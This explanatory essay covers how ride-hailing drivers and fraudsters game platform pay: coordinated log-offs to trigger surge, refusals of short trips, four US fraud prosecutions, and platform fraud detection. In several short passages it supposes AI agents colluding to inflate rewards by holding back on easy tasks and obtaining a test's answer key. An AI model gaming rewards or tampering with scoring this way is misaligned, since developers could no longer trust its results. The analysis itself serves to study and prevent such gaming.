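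The drivers complained that Uber kept 35 to 40% of the fare. Lyft replied that most of its drivers averaged $20 an hour and that manipulating surge was grounds for deactivation. Uber repeated its 2017 statement almost word for word. A drivers' group called Drive United said that the drivers were working within the companies' terms. That claim has some merit, since drivers may log off whenever they like, and doing so becomes manipulation only when they agree to log off together and come straight back. Zalmanson, who was more cautious than the headlines about his study, told Youn that his team had found "some incidents" of attempted coordination and that only Uber could identify such surges with near certainty.

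In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020), Schröder, Storch and colleagues looked for signs of log-offs in Uber's prices. From 31 May to 25 June 2019, just after the airport story, they collected about 28 million price estimates on 137 routes in 59 urban areas, requesting a new one every 2 to 30 seconds. They split each fare into a base cost, which changes slowly with traffic, and a surge fee, which can jump within minutes. On the route from Reagan National to Washington's Union Station, the surge fee stayed high during commuting hours, as expected. Late in the evening, the surge fee repeatedly spiked and fell while the base cost was steady.

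Schröder and colleagues tested whether arriving passengers could explain a spike like that by comparing the number of seats on arriving planes with the surge fee. They found no apparent correlation between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., which makes ordinary demand a less likely explanation. The result also fits a little awkwardly with the driver's account, because log-offs timed to landings should produce some correlation, though it may be too faint to see when planes land every few minutes.

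They found similar evening or afternoon spikes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and New York, but no significant surge activity in Brussels or Johannesburg. They could not observe how many drivers were online anywhere, and they acknowledge that the prices don't prove that drivers caused the spikes. Price cycles can also arise without any scheming by drivers. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) mentions a model in which a pricing rule with only two prices, high and low, produces them. So I trust the inference most at Reagan National, where drivers described on camera what the prices seem to show.

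Tripathy reports in a 2021 dissertation, *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies*, that researchers at Didi said the company had seen drivers coordinate turning off their apps to trigger surge.

### When a joint log-off pays

A driver who logs off alone may lose a passenger to someone who stayed online. Schröder and colleagues analyse this risk in a game between two drivers. On average, *D* customers want a ride, with *D* between one and two. If the number of drivers online, *S*, is less than *D*, the fare rises by the maximum surge fee times (*D* − *S*)/*D*. Drivers who have logged off can return fast enough to earn the higher fare, but a driver who stayed online gets the first customer.

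Suppose the ordinary fare is $20 and the maximum surge fee is $10. If riders accept any price, the drivers earn these amounts on average:

| Customers (*D*) | Both stay online: each earns | One logs off: he earns | One logs off: the other earns | Both log off: each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $12.00 | $4.33 | $21.67 | $18.00 |
| 1.6 | $16.00 | $14.25 | $23.75 | $24.00 |
| 1.8 | $18.00 | $19.56 | $24.44 | $27.00 |

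With 1.2 customers, each driver does better by staying online whatever the other does, so a joint log-off fails even though both would gain from it. With 1.6, each does best by copying the other. With 1.8, each does better by logging off whatever the other does.

Trust therefore matters most when demand is moderate. A parking lot is a good place to build it because drivers can talk to one another and see who breaks the agreement. Yu and colleagues quote a Los Angeles driver who wanted people to take turns at the airport entrance holding a sign that said to stay logged off until surge reached 2.5 times the normal fare.

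Riders who give up when the price rises make the scheme riskier, since a driver may come back online to find nobody waiting. When Schröder and colleagues added such riders to their model, logging off was profitable in a narrower range of conditions. They also simulated 160 drivers at one location and got much the same pattern as at Reagan National, with long surges at rush hour and short spikes at other times. But they programmed the drivers to maximise the group's earnings and to stay offline for at most 20 minutes. The simulation therefore shows that the pay rule gives drivers enough reason to produce such spikes, but not whether real drivers would manage to cooperate.

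Drivers may not even gain from logging off together in the long run. In the model of Yu and colleagues, all drivers log off when the price falls below one threshold and return when it rises above another. In one example, where riders value a trip at anything from 0 to 1, the price climbs from 0.3 to 0.9 while everybody is offline. Then all the drivers return, and the platform lowers the price until they log off again. Nobody wants to return early, because a driver who is alone online would have to drive far to most pickups. Under certain conditions this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no driver can do better by changing strategy alone.

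Yet Yu and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently dense market, drivers as a group earn less from such a cycle than they would at the best steady price. A few collect the peak price, but many take trips as the price falls, and all of them spend more time waiting. Riders as a group may benefit. A driver who remembers the $19 surge better than the cheap trips after it could easily overestimate what drivers earn from the cycle.

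The platform can gain from collusion as well. *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms* (Tripathy, Bai and Heese, 2023) models drivers who hide only as many cars as they need to trigger surge, take turns being online and share the earnings equally. This is profitable when passengers are moderately sensitive to waiting. If passengers hardly mind waiting, they care relatively more about price, so surge drives too many away. If they hate waiting, too many leave because cars are scarce. Passengers at airports and concert venues, who have few alternatives, probably fall in between.

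Because the platform keeps a share of every fare, it can sometimes earn more from fewer, more expensive rides. Tripathy and colleagues suggest that this may explain why companies have not acted more forcefully against coordinated log-offs. Their numerical example shows that a platform could profit from log-offs, but it uses a surge price about seven times the base price, so it is weak evidence of how often platforms do profit.

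### What a platform can do about log-offs

Schröder and colleagues doubt that capping the surge fee works, though they report that a cap followed the first stories from Reagan National. In the example above, cutting the maximum fee from $10 to $4 would keep both drivers online when there are 1.8 customers. But with two customers, neither driver risks missing out, so logging off raises their earnings however small the fee. Where riders are very sensitive to price, a cap could make the problem worse, presumably because it keeps the fare below the level that would put riders off.

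Yu and colleagues recommend a price floor instead. If the price can't fall very far, drivers have less reason to go offline and wait for it to recover. Their rule of thumb is to set the floor at the price where ride demand is double what it would be at the best steady price. But with a floor, the platform takes longer to clear a surplus of drivers after a quiet spell.

Tripathy and colleagues examine two further remedies. A platform can pay a bonus on each trip to drivers who stayed online after their previous trip. The bonus works only if drivers earn as much with it as they would by colluding, so the platform benefits only if its revenue is higher without the collusion. Alternatively, the platform can lock drivers out for a while after they log off. In the model, a long enough lockout always stops the collusion and has no direct cost to the platform.

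A half-hour freeze may not deter drivers in a real parking lot. Some of the drivers at Reagan National waited for hours anyway, so they would lose little from a freeze unless they lost their place in line or missed the evening rush. The freeze should deter a driver who could otherwise earn his normal $30 an hour, since a $12 surge is worth only 24 minutes of his work. If the waiting drivers logged off despite the freeze, the airport would have a real shortage for half an hour. The freeze also penalizes drivers who log off only to take a meal break.

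A platform could also change which drivers it counts when setting the price. In the model of Yu and colleagues, the price depends only on drivers who are online, not on those waiting offline to return. If the platform also counted drivers who had been online in the lot a few minutes earlier, drivers could not raise the price by logging off for two minutes. But some of the drivers it counted would really have gone home, so surge would rise too slowly in a true shortage.

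Keeping the rule secret is less promising. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a study that uses language models as simulated drivers, notes that earlier models of surge manipulation all assume drivers know the pricing rule. For instance, *Hiding in plain sight* (Bai, Heese and Tripathy, 2023) models a platform that sets its surge policy expecting drivers to understand it and hide their cars. Uber does not publish its surge algorithm, but to manipulate it a driver needs to know only that fewer cars mean a higher price. According to the Warwick researchers, secrecy was also one reason drivers became resentful enough to game the system.

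### Why a multiplier makes drivers refuse short trips

A driver can refuse trips without coordinating with anyone. Under Uber's old surge multiplier, a driver earned 60% more than the standard fare on any trip that started in a 1.6x area. Drivers didn't think this was fair across trips, although it seems to be. One driver quoted in *Driver Surge Pricing* disliked short trips "ESPECIALLY when I'm picking up in a waning surge zone".

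Nikhil Garg of Stanford and Hamid Nazerzadeh, who worked at both the University of Southern California and Uber, explain why in the paper. They model a single driver who receives requests at random intervals for trips of random length. The driver sees how long each trip will take and may refuse it without penalty. Conditions switch at random between ordinary periods and surge, and a trip pays the rate in force when it began, even if surge ends on the way. The driver wants the highest long-run hourly earnings, counting waiting time as part of those hours. The platform wants her to accept every request.

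If conditions never changed, paying the same amount for every minute would be incentive compatible, meaning a driver could not gain by refusing trips. Long trips would keep her busy for longer, but she would have to wait for them, which would cancel the advantage. When surge comes and goes, she can gain by refusing short trips during surge, because a long trip keeps paying the high rate after surge ends, while a short one may use up her only chance at it. In ordinary periods, she can gain by refusing long trips that might make her miss the next surge.

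Suppose base pay is $1 a minute, surge doubles it, and surge will end during the driver's next trip. Over the following hour, with no gaps between trips, she earns:

| Next trip | With a 2x multiplier | With a flat $15 surge payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, then 50 minutes of ordinary work | $20 + $50 = $70 | $10 + $15 + $50 = $75 |
| 60 minutes | $120 | $60 + $15 = $75 |

With the multiplier, the long trip earns the driver $50 more than the short one. If she refuses the short trip and no other surge trip comes, she earns $60 from ordinary work. Ignoring waiting time, she earns more on average by refusing if her chance of getting the long trip before surge ends is better than one in six. With the flat payment, both trips earn $75, so refusing the short one can't raise her earnings and may lower them.

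When she refuses a trip, the passenger waits longer, and a less selective or less experienced driver is left with it. When the app hid the destination, some drivers phoned the passenger to ask, or drove to the pickup and cancelled there.

### The compatible rule and Uber's flat version

Garg and Nazerzadeh then derive a rule under which refusing does not pay. For a surge trip lasting *t*, the driver receives

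*w*(*t*) = *m* × *t* + *z* × *q*(*t*),

where *m* is a rate per unit of time, *z* is a sum of money, and *q*(*t*) is the probability that surge is over when the trip ends. If surge ends at rate *a* and begins at rate *b*, then

*q*(*t*) = *a*/(*a* + *b*) × (1 − exp(−(*a* + *b*)*t*)).

The second part of the payment compensates the driver for the surge she may miss while she is busy. In one of the paper's illustrations, *a* is 4 and *b* is 1. If the unit of time is an hour, the average surge lasts 15 minutes and the average ordinary period lasts an hour. If *z* is $20, the extra payment is about $5 for a 5-minute trip, $9 for 10 minutes, $15 for half an hour and $16 for an hour. The payment rises quickly and then levels off, so it is close to a fixed sum for all but the shortest trips.

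This is roughly what Uber adopted. Its additive surge pays the normal fare plus a flat amount, with some adjustment for very long trips, and drivers see "$7.8" on the map where they used to see "1.6x". A flat amount is easier to explain than an exponential formula, but it only approximates that formula, paying somewhat too much for short trips and too little for long ones. In numerical comparisons, additive surge was incentive compatible under far more of the conditions common in ride-hailing than multiplicative surge was. Under those conditions, surge is up to three times as lucrative as ordinary work and lasts long enough for only one or two trips.

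The flat payment does worse when surge lasts. If surge continued for the whole hour in the example, six 10-minute trips would earn $150 and one long trip would earn $75, so drivers would start refusing long trips. Under the multiplier, either choice would earn $120. Garg and Nazerzadeh suggest that a multiplier may be better for predictable demand that lasts all day, although switching between formulas would confuse drivers.

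Pay during ordinary periods is harder to fix. The compatible rule has to pay more per minute for long ordinary trips than for short ones, to make up for the surge a driver might miss. If surge pays enough more than ordinary periods, she won't accept every ordinary trip under any rule, because she would rather wait for the next surge. Uber's redesign changed only the extra pay during surge, so it did not address this problem.

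### The test on trips in Austin

Garg and Nazerzadeh tested the theory on public data from RideAustin, a non-profit ride-hailing company in Texas that paid surge as a multiplier. They analysed 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers between February and April 2017. About 70% of the trips had no surge.

To estimate what a driver would have earned by refusing a trip, they looked for another driver who had just dropped off a passenger nearby and had not yet started a new trip. They did this for each accepted trip and compared what the two drivers earned over the next 90 minutes. They then recalculated every driver's pay with flat surge payments, set to keep total spending at each surge level the same.

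Under the multiplier, only trips longer than the median became more valuable as surge increased. Even at high surge, drivers would often have earned more by refusing a short trip. Under flat payments, trips of all lengths became more valuable on average, and a short trip at high surge was worth about $15 an hour more than under the multiplier.

This was a simulation on past trips, and nobody in Austin received the flat payments. Garg and Nazerzadeh assumed that drivers would have behaved the same way under the new formula, even though a redesign is meant to change their behaviour. They also had to infer where drivers were between trips. Errors in those locations would affect both formulas about equally, because Garg and Nazerzadeh used the same pairs of drivers for each, so I find the comparison between formulas more convincing than the individual amounts. Nazerzadeh's job at Uber is a reason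 for some caution, but the data and code are public. The test does not show whether Uber's own drivers refused fewer short trips after the change.

### What flat surge leaves open

The proof covers one driver whose only decision is which trips to accept. She knows how often requests arrive and how long surge tends to last, but she can't affect when it begins. The proof doesn't account for location. These assumptions are reasonable for studying refusals, since one driver among many hardly affects the price. But they exclude the joint log-off, in which 120 drivers control when surge begins by logging off together.

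Flat surge still rewards drivers for logging off together. If a two-minute log-off triggers a $15 surge, every driver who then gets a passenger gains $15. In the example with base pay of $1 a minute, a 2x multiplier would have added only $10 to a 10-minute trip. The redesign therefore makes logging off more profitable for trips under 15 minutes and less profitable only for longer ones. The driver at Reagan National spoke of surges of $10, $12 and $19, which suggests that flat surge was already in use there, although he may have been describing a multiplier's effect on a typical fare.

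Redesigning an AI model's reward offers similarly limited protection. If an agent can choose which tasks to attempt, and the reward is too high for some of them, training will teach it to skip the others. Correcting the formula should help with that, as it does with drivers. But suppose the developer gives larger rewards for tasks that few agents solve, to encourage work on hard problems. Agents could then raise the reward for an easy task by all holding back on it, much as the drivers raised the fare. The drivers met in a parking lot to arrange this, but agents might not need to meet if cheating spreads from one to another. The developer could prevent this manipulation by estimating each task's difficulty from something the agents can't influence, such as an earlier model's results.

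## False locations, stolen identities and altered payment records: four US prosecutions

A better pay formula helps only if the company applies it to accurate records. In four US criminal cases, people made money by falsifying the records. A group in Massachusetts opened driver accounts under stolen names, two men in Brooklyn sold an app that misreported a car's location, and a man in Orlando inflated the recorded length of trips. Five people got the delivery company DoorDash to pay for the same orders hundreds of times. Each scheme in this list came closer than the one before it to the payment record, which determines whom the company pays and how much.

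### Massachusetts: accounts under stolen names

Applicants to drive for a ride-hailing company in Massachusetts have to pass checks of the sex offender registry and their criminal and driving records. From about January 2019 to April 2021, a group of Brazilian nationals used other people's identities to pass these checks and open driver accounts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nineteen Brazilian Nationals Charged in Nationwide Conspiracy to Open Fraudulent Driver Accounts*, the group stole more than 2,000 identities and defrauded at least five ride-hailing and delivery companies. It rented or sold the accounts to people who couldn't get their own, often because they had no right to work in the United States.

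The Record's *Brazilian gang defrauds Uber, Lyft, DoorDash using GPS spoofing and stolen IDs*, which draws on court documents, reports that the gang rented out ride-hailing accounts for $250 to $300 a week and delivery accounts for $150. The members agreed on prices in a WhatsApp group called "Mafia" to avoid undercutting one another.

Renting an approved account let drivers get around the background check. An approved account is a proxy for a vetted driver, and passengers who rely on it assume that the company has checked the person driving. Renting an account is not in itself gaming a reward, because someone who rented one and drove real passengers earned the fare.

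But the group also gamed referral bonuses, opening some accounts only to refer other fake accounts as new drivers. A screenshot in the WhatsApp group showed that one member had earned $194,800 from DoorDash for 487 accounts, or $400 each. Requiring new drivers to complete some trips first, as Uber did in Lethbridge, might not have helped, because someone renting the account could complete them with real customers. Abolishing the bonus would not have ended the rental trade, since $400 is less than three weeks' rent on a delivery account.

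Some members also invented trips. A jury convicted Thiago De Souza Prado in 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Revere, Massachusetts Man Sentenced in Nationwide Rideshare and Delivery Account Fraud Scheme* summarises the trial evidence, which included an app the group called "the drone" that reported rides that never happened and made real ones look longer and more expensive.

Priscila Barbosa admitted creating over 2,000 fraudulent accounts. She received about $791,000 in rent and payments from the companies, according to the Advocate's *Saugus woman pleads guilty to nationwide rideshare and delivery account fraud scheme*. Members of the group obtained some of the identities by photographing customers' driving licences while delivering alcohol. The victims later had tax forms in their names for income that other people had earned. The U.S. Department of Justice now advises customers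 on its case page, *U.S. v. Wemerson Dutra Aguiar and U.S. v. Priscila Barbosa, et al*, that they need not let a delivery driver photograph their identification.

In China, access to a driver account had cost as little as seven yuan, or about a dollar. The Massachusetts group could charge hundreds of dollars a week partly because the checks made accounts hard to get. Strict checks make it more expensive for a banned driver to return under another name, but they also make stolen identities more valuable.

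### Brooklyn: a false location and leaked trip information

From November 2018 to August 2024, Eliahou Paldiel of Queens and Carlos Arturo Suarez Palacios of New Jersey sold modified phones and apps to more than 800 drivers. The indictment identifies the defrauded company only as "Rideshare Company-1", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary, *Two Individuals Charged in Multi-Million Dollar Scheme to Defraud Rideshare Customers*. Uber confirmed that it was the victim, according to *Feds Crack Down on Uber Fraud Scheme, “Screwber” Masterminds Charged* in The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers.

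The men sold two apps with different functions. Fake GPS falsified an input, the driver's location. It made a driver appear to be in a surge area, so that he collected the surge fee without going there, or placed him in a waiting queue at a location he had not reached. The passenger paid a fee meant to attract drivers to the area, and the drivers who had come lost trips to someone farther away.

Screwber showed the driver information that Uber withheld until he accepted a request, such as the passenger's destination and the approximate fare. He could then decline the poor trips and keep the lucrative ones. Screwber didn't falsify his position or the trips, which Uber recorded correctly, but he chose them using information he had no right to see.

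This difference affects the remedy. Screwber was worth buying only because some trips paid much better than others for the time they took. If Uber set pay so that drivers gained nothing by refusing a trip, knowing the destination in advance would be worth little. The flat surge payment was a step in that direction, but it did not account for trips that ended where there were no further passengers. Uber could also have made Screwber worthless by showing destinations to all drivers, but then they could all have refused the poor trips.

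No such change would have made Fake GPS worthless, because a driver gains by faking their location whenever a company pays more for being in one place than in another. To prevent this, Uber would have to give up surge pricing or find another way to establish where drivers are.

Prosecutors said the drivers earned about $40 million through the modified phones, an average of $50,000 each. Much of this was probably ordinary fares for real rides, since prosecutors described the fraudulent surge fees only as "millions of dollars". These figures come from the indictment, and prosecutors did not have to prove them at trial. Paldiel and Suarez first pleaded not guilty. According to GDELT Cloud's *Developers of NYC 'Screwber' app sentenced to 2 years* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a single news article, they later pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy and received two years in prison.

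Uber also claimed that the 800 drivers had forced it to limit access to work for tens of thousands of others in New York. It said the scheme had contributed to a fall in its utilisation rate, roughly the share of drivers' time spent on trips, so it had locked more drivers out of the app. Drivers who keep refusing trips do spend more time waiting, but 800 drivers spread over almost six years are unlikely to account for much of a citywide problem, and Uber had a motive to blame somebody else for the lockouts.

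### The sale of ready-made exploits

Screwber cost $600 at the start and $300 a month after that, according to BK Reader's *Two Accused in Alleged Scam Targeting Uber Drivers and Riders*. A driver who worked 20 days a month needed to earn an extra $15 a day to cover the monthly fee, and one good surge fee or one better airport trip could bring that in. The driver didn't need to know how to modify a phone, because one person with that skill could supply hundreds of people without it. The Massachusetts group similarly supplied accounts to people who couldn't have forged an application on their own.

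The sellers received at least $1.5 million through one payment service. That averages $1,875 for each of the 800 drivers, enough for the initial fee and about four months of Screwber. Most buyers may have quit after a few months or paid in other ways. CBS News' *2 charged in "Screwber" app scheme* reports that investigators did not know the sellers' full income. Even so, a subscription gave the sellers a reason to keep the apps working. A driver who discovers a trick himself does not share the sellers' interest in spreading it, because other drivers who use it will compete with him for the same trips.

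A seller is also a better target for enforcement than a buyer. If Uber bans one driver who uses Fake GPS, the other 800 can carry on, whereas arresting the supplier may cut off all of them. The authorities took nearly six years to make that arrest, but a seller in prison can't easily reopen under another name, the way many sellers in China had.

### Orlando: one man on both sides of the trip

WKMG's *Kissimmee man accused of using stolen identities to rip off Uber* (2022) describes the indictment of Jesus Alejandro Millan Gomez of Kissimmee, Florida, whose alleged scheme did not require surge fees or bonuses. According to the indictment, he ran driver accounts under the stolen identities of five people in 2018 and 2019. He would request a short ride from a passenger account, pay with a low-value Uber gift card, and then change the destination to somewhere much farther away. The card could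 not cover the new fare, but Uber paid the driver account for the longer trip.

Millan Gomez pleaded guilty in July 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Kissimmee Resident Pleads Guilty To Wire Fraud Scheme Targeting Rideshare Service* (2023) adds that other people, in Mexico and elsewhere, set up the passenger accounts for him. He used several phones at once to match those accounts with his drivers, and a false-location app to make the car appear to have covered the extra distance. The scheme cost the company $232,994.87.

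Suppose a $10 gift card pays for a short ride, the recorded trip grows until the fare is $90, and the driver's share is 75%. Uber pays the driver account $67.50 but has received only $10. Millan Gomez gains the $57.50 difference, and Uber loses it. At that rate he would have needed about 3,450 trips to collect the full amount.

The fake-trip trade in Asia depended on bonuses and coupons, but the Orlando fraud involved no promotion that Uber could have cut. Uber credited the driver with money it hadn't collected from the passenger, which was in effect an unintended subsidy. The likely purpose of crediting drivers this way was reasonable, since an honest driver who takes a passenger farther than planned should not lose his pay because the passenger's card can't cover the full fare.

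The company could have fixed this weakness by paying drivers only what passengers had already paid, but honest drivers would then have lost money whenever a card failed. A better solution is to check that the passenger can pay the new fare before accepting the new destination, which would leave the formula for drivers' pay unchanged. The Justice Department calls the problem a "then-existing weakness", so the company has presumably fixed it.

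Millan Gomez came closer to controlling the payment record than the Brooklyn drivers, who falsified a location that influenced the price of a real ride. He created a trip with no passenger and chose the size of the payment. But he still had to get Uber's software to record the trip as real, and he couldn't change the record afterwards.

### DoorDash: the same order, paid again and again

The DoorDash group could change the company's order records. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Delivery Driver Pleads Guilty To Defrauding San Francisco Food Delivery Company* (2025), former driver Sayee Chaitanya Reddy Devagiri admitted that he placed expensive orders from customer accounts. He then used an employee's credentials to enter DoorDash's software and assign the orders to driver accounts that he and his partners controlled. The group used those accounts to report the orders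 as delivered, and DoorDash paid.

Next, he used the same software to change an order from "delivered" back to "in process". He again assigned it to one of the group's driver accounts, the group used the account to report another delivery, and DoorDash paid a second time. A cycle usually took less than five minutes, and the group repeated it hundreds of times for many of the orders. Between November 2020 and February 2021, the group took more than $2.5 million.

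Devagiri's scheme was reward tampering because he changed the entry that triggered the payment. By the second cycle, he could reuse the old order as long as the record listed it as unfinished. The other three schemes gave the companies false information about drivers or trips, or exploited information the drivers shouldn't have had.

Changing the pay formula could not have prevented this, because under any formula DoorDash pays something for a delivery, and the group could choose how many deliveries the record showed. Suppose an order pays $10 and the group resets it 300 times to collect $3,000. If DoorDash halves the payment, the group can collect the same amount by resetting the order 600 times. The lower rate halves what the group earns per hour, but it does the same to honest drivers, so cheating remains just as attractive in comparison. Nor would it have helped to pay by distance, by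 waiting time or by a formula proven to ensure that no driver gains by refusing an order.

DoorDash could have blocked repeat payments for the same order, which would have forced the group to place a new order for every payment. This would protect the ledger but not address how much a delivery should earn. It would also fail if the employee's credentials could override it.

More generally, the company has to limit who can change the record. Some employees presumably need to reopen orders, for instance when a customer says the food never came, but they don't need to be able to choose the next driver and release another payment without someone else's approval. The software could keep every earlier status instead of overwriting it, and alert someone when an order returns to "in process" for the third time. The company could also check its record against the restaurant's, which would show one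 meal instead of 300.

The same applies to AI agents that try to get the answer key to a test, because a more carefully designed score gives no protection if the agent can access the system that issues it.

The DoorDash case differs from the others because the group needed only one employee's login to get inside the company's system. The Massachusetts and Orlando groups had no inside access, so they needed thousands of identities or fake passengers to get money out. The Justice Department does not explain how Devagiri obtained the login. If he stole the password, stronger login security might have kept him out, but it wouldn't work against an employee who was willing to help.

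Outsiders can also tamper with a system's records. Daniel Abayev and Peter Leyman hacked the electronic dispatch system that set the order of taxis at New York's JFK airport. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, this enabled up to 1,000 fraudulent taxi trips a day. Some of the Brooklyn drivers got a better place in an airport queue by falsifying their location. Abayev and Leyman altered the queue itself, so checking where the taxis really were would not have been enough to stop them. A court sentenced Abayev to four years in prison and Leyman to two.

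### How long the schemes ran, and what the courts ordered

| Case | How long it ran | Money involved | Prison sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | over two years | $791,000 received by Barbosa alone | time served to 70 months |
| Brooklyn | almost six years | about $40 million earned by drivers, including fares for real rides | two years for the two sellers |
| Orlando | up to two years | $232,994.87 | at least two years under the law |
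| DoorDash | up to four months | about $2.6 million | time served to 25 months |

The DoorDash scheme was the shortest and made by far the most money per person. Five people took about $518,000 each in four months, while the average Brooklyn driver took in $50,000 over up to six years, much of it by giving real rides. Fraud mixed in with ordinary work is probably harder to notice than fraud that takes more than $20,000 a day for deliveries no one received. But these are only four cases, all of them prosecuted, and nobody knows how long undetected frauds last.

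Punishment came slowly. Uber's investigators discovered the Massachusetts group in 2020, told the FBI and tracked its members while it was still operating. The first charges followed in May 2021. The DoorDash group stopped in February 2021, but a grand jury didn't indict four of its members until August 2024, and a court handed down the last sentence in early 2026. A platform can block an account within minutes, so for most drivers deactivation is a much more immediate threat than prison.

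The length of a prison sentence had little to do with the amount taken. Prado's 70 months was the longest, and he lost his appeal in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man Convicted of Wire Fraud Fails to Toss 70-Month Jail Sentence* (2025). Barbosa got 36 months. Most of the others in Massachusetts got between 20 and 45 months, and the leader of a similar stolen-identity scheme prosecuted in San Diego got 34, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Nationwide Wire Fraud Scheme* (2022). The longest DoorDash sentence was 25 months, for a group that took more than three times as much as Barbosa.

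This is partly because aggravated identity theft carries a mandatory two years on top of any other sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Convicted in Rideshare and Delivery Account Fraud Scheme* (2023). Millan Gomez pleaded guilty to the same offence, so he faced at least two years for a much smaller sum. The DoorDash defendants were not charged with it. Prado also went to trial, whereas most of his co-defendants pleaded guilty.

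By January 2024, courts had sentenced 14 of the 18 people indicted in Massachusetts and three were still at large, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Fall River Man Sentenced to Thirty-Two Months in Prison*. One defendant had pleaded guilty and then fled the country before sentencing.

Recovering the money is a separate matter. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Members Of Conspiracy To Steal More Than $2.5 Million From DoorDash Sentenced* lists what the judge ordered each defendant to repay as restitution, and what three of them had to forfeit:

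| Defendant | Prison | Restitution | Forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duarte | 25 months | $2,590,195 | $336,712 |
| Anne | 22 months | $2,590,195 | none listed |
| Devagiri | 21 months | $2,590,195 | $356,732 |
| Mandadapu | 12 months | $2,590,195 | none listed |
| Bottenhorn | time served | $2,127,216 | $244,247 |

The restitution orders add up to almost $12.5 million, but they almost certainly overlap, because restitution repays a loss only once. Overlapping orders let DoorDash pursue whichever defendant has money, so one who kept a fifth of the proceeds could owe five times what he gained. The forfeitures total about $938,000, or 36% of the loss. A court order does not guarantee payment, so DoorDash may never recover the rest.

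Financial penalties in Massachusetts were smaller. The court fined Barbosa $20,000, about 2.5% of what she had received, and Prado $50,000. The Brooklyn indictment charged the two sellers but none of the 800 drivers, who had most of the money. To recover it, Uber or its passengers would have to pursue hundreds of people and work out which part of each fare was fraudulent.

Restitution alone is a weak deterrent, even when the cheat has to return everything gained. In the earlier deterrence condition, the cheat loses *g* but the further penalty *F* is zero. Suppose one of the DoorDash group could have earned $15,000 from four months of honest deliveries, and cheating brought in $518,000. If the only penalty was returning the money, DoorDash would need to catch 97% of such cheats to make honesty pay better. A 50% detection rate would be enough only if the cheat considered prison and any other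 penalties as bad as losing a further $488,000. Two years in prison might well be that bad, but it would deter only someone who expected to be prosecuted.

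## How platforms detect fake trips and collusion

Few people who fake trips are prosecuted. For the rest, the risk depends mostly on whether the platform's software detects them. Engineers at Uber and Grab have described their detection systems in some detail but have published few figures on how much fraud the systems catch.

### Rules written by analysts

Until about 2015, Uber had no single place for its fraud checks. One team's code decided which drivers could sign up and another's handled trips. An analyst who wanted a new check had to ask an engineer, who needed about an hour to write and deploy it. Diao and Geracioti (2017), in *Mastermind*, describe the replacement, a rules engine. This is a program that stores many if-then rules and runs them whenever a user does something that might involve fraud, such as signing up, logging in or requesting a ride. A ride request goes through these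 steps:

1. Mastermind asks another service for facts about the request, such as how many rides the account has requested in the last hour.
2. That service looks up some of the facts live and takes others from storage.
3. One or more machine-learning models use the facts to calculate risk scores.
4. Mastermind runs its rules on the facts and the scores together.
5. It carries out the actions attached to every rule that fires.

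A rule fires only if all its conditions are true. A rule might require that the account is less than a day old, has requested more than five rides in an hour, and uses a phone that ten other accounts have used. Analysts can set different thresholds for different cities. At moderate risk, Mastermind slows down the account's ride requests to gain time for more analysis. At high risk, it may reject the request and ban the user. It can run 300 complex rules in 30 milliseconds.

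Uber also used machine learning extensively, but it kept the rules because fraudsters changed their methods faster than it could train a model. Its fraud system checked about two dozen types of event, but the small team built models only for the important and complicated ones, such as trip requests.

A risk analyst interviewed by Uber in 2016 said that when she found a suspicious pattern, she tested hundreds of combinations of features on 30 days of past data to find a rule that would stop most of the fraud. A rule she wrote on a Monday would go live that Thursday. Mastermind's second version let analysts write, test and deploy a rule in minutes. They could also run a new rule in a test mode, which records what the rule would have done without affecting anybody. The test mode shows how often a rule fires, but not how many of the people it flags are cheating.

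According to Diao and Geracioti, most fraud-detection rules work for several weeks before fraudsters adapt and the rules produce more false positives. Suppose a rule flags 80 cheats and 20 honest users in its first week. If 70 of the cheats then change their method, the rule flags only 10 cheats and the same 20 honest users, so two thirds of the users it flags are honest.

### Why the labels arrive late

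To evaluate a rule or train a model, a company needs labels, which are records of whether past cases were fraudulent. A common label is the chargeback, a refund that a bank makes when a cardholder disputes a payment. Cardholders may not notice a false charge for weeks. In *How Careem is detecting identity fraud using graph-based deep learning*, a post about a Dubai ride-hailing company, O'Brien writes that accurately identifying chargeback fraud can take between 30 days and two months. By then, the fraudsters may have moved on to another method.

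A chargeback is an imperfect proxy for fraud. It works fairly well for stolen cards, but in the Chinese fake-trip trade the fake passenger, called a "nurse", paid the fare willingly and the driver repaid her, so neither had a reason to dispute the charge. A model trained on chargebacks would treat those trips as examples of honest behaviour.

Careem took its training labels from past investigations. It labelled customers as fraudulent if its staff or its older rules had blocked them and they had not asked customer care for a review within a certain period. A model trained this way partly learns to repeat earlier decisions. The labels are wrong for honest customers who were blocked and didn't ask for a review, and for fraudsters whom nobody caught. Careem had enough undetected fraudsters in its data to harm the training, so its team used their knowledge of the platform to write rules that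 corrected many of the labels.

In early tests, about 85% of the customers the model flagged carried the fraud label (its precision). The model found over 50% of the blocked customers (its recall), but the share of all fraudsters it would have found is unknown.

A supervised model learns from labelled examples what distinguished past fraud from honest use, but even perfect labels cover only the fraud that a company has already discovered. If all the known fraudsters used new accounts and stolen cards, the model will probably give a low fraud score to an old account used to stage trips with its owner's card, because similar accounts in its training data were honest.

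### Early warnings and unusual behaviour

Uber's *Project RADAR* (2022) describes a system that tries to detect an attack before the losses are final. It tracks chargebacks and completed orders for which Uber could not collect payment. Both totals keep changing for weeks, as more customers dispute charges and some late payments arrive.

RADAR divides Uber's business into small segments and forecasts each one from its past trend and seasonal pattern. A large departure from the forecast may be caused by an attack or just by more customers than usual, so RADAR also estimates what the losses will be once they settle. If a segment shows $5,000 in losses after two days, and in the past about a quarter of its final losses had appeared by then, RADAR projects a final loss of $20,000. If the projected loss is well above the normal level, RADAR opens a task for an analyst.

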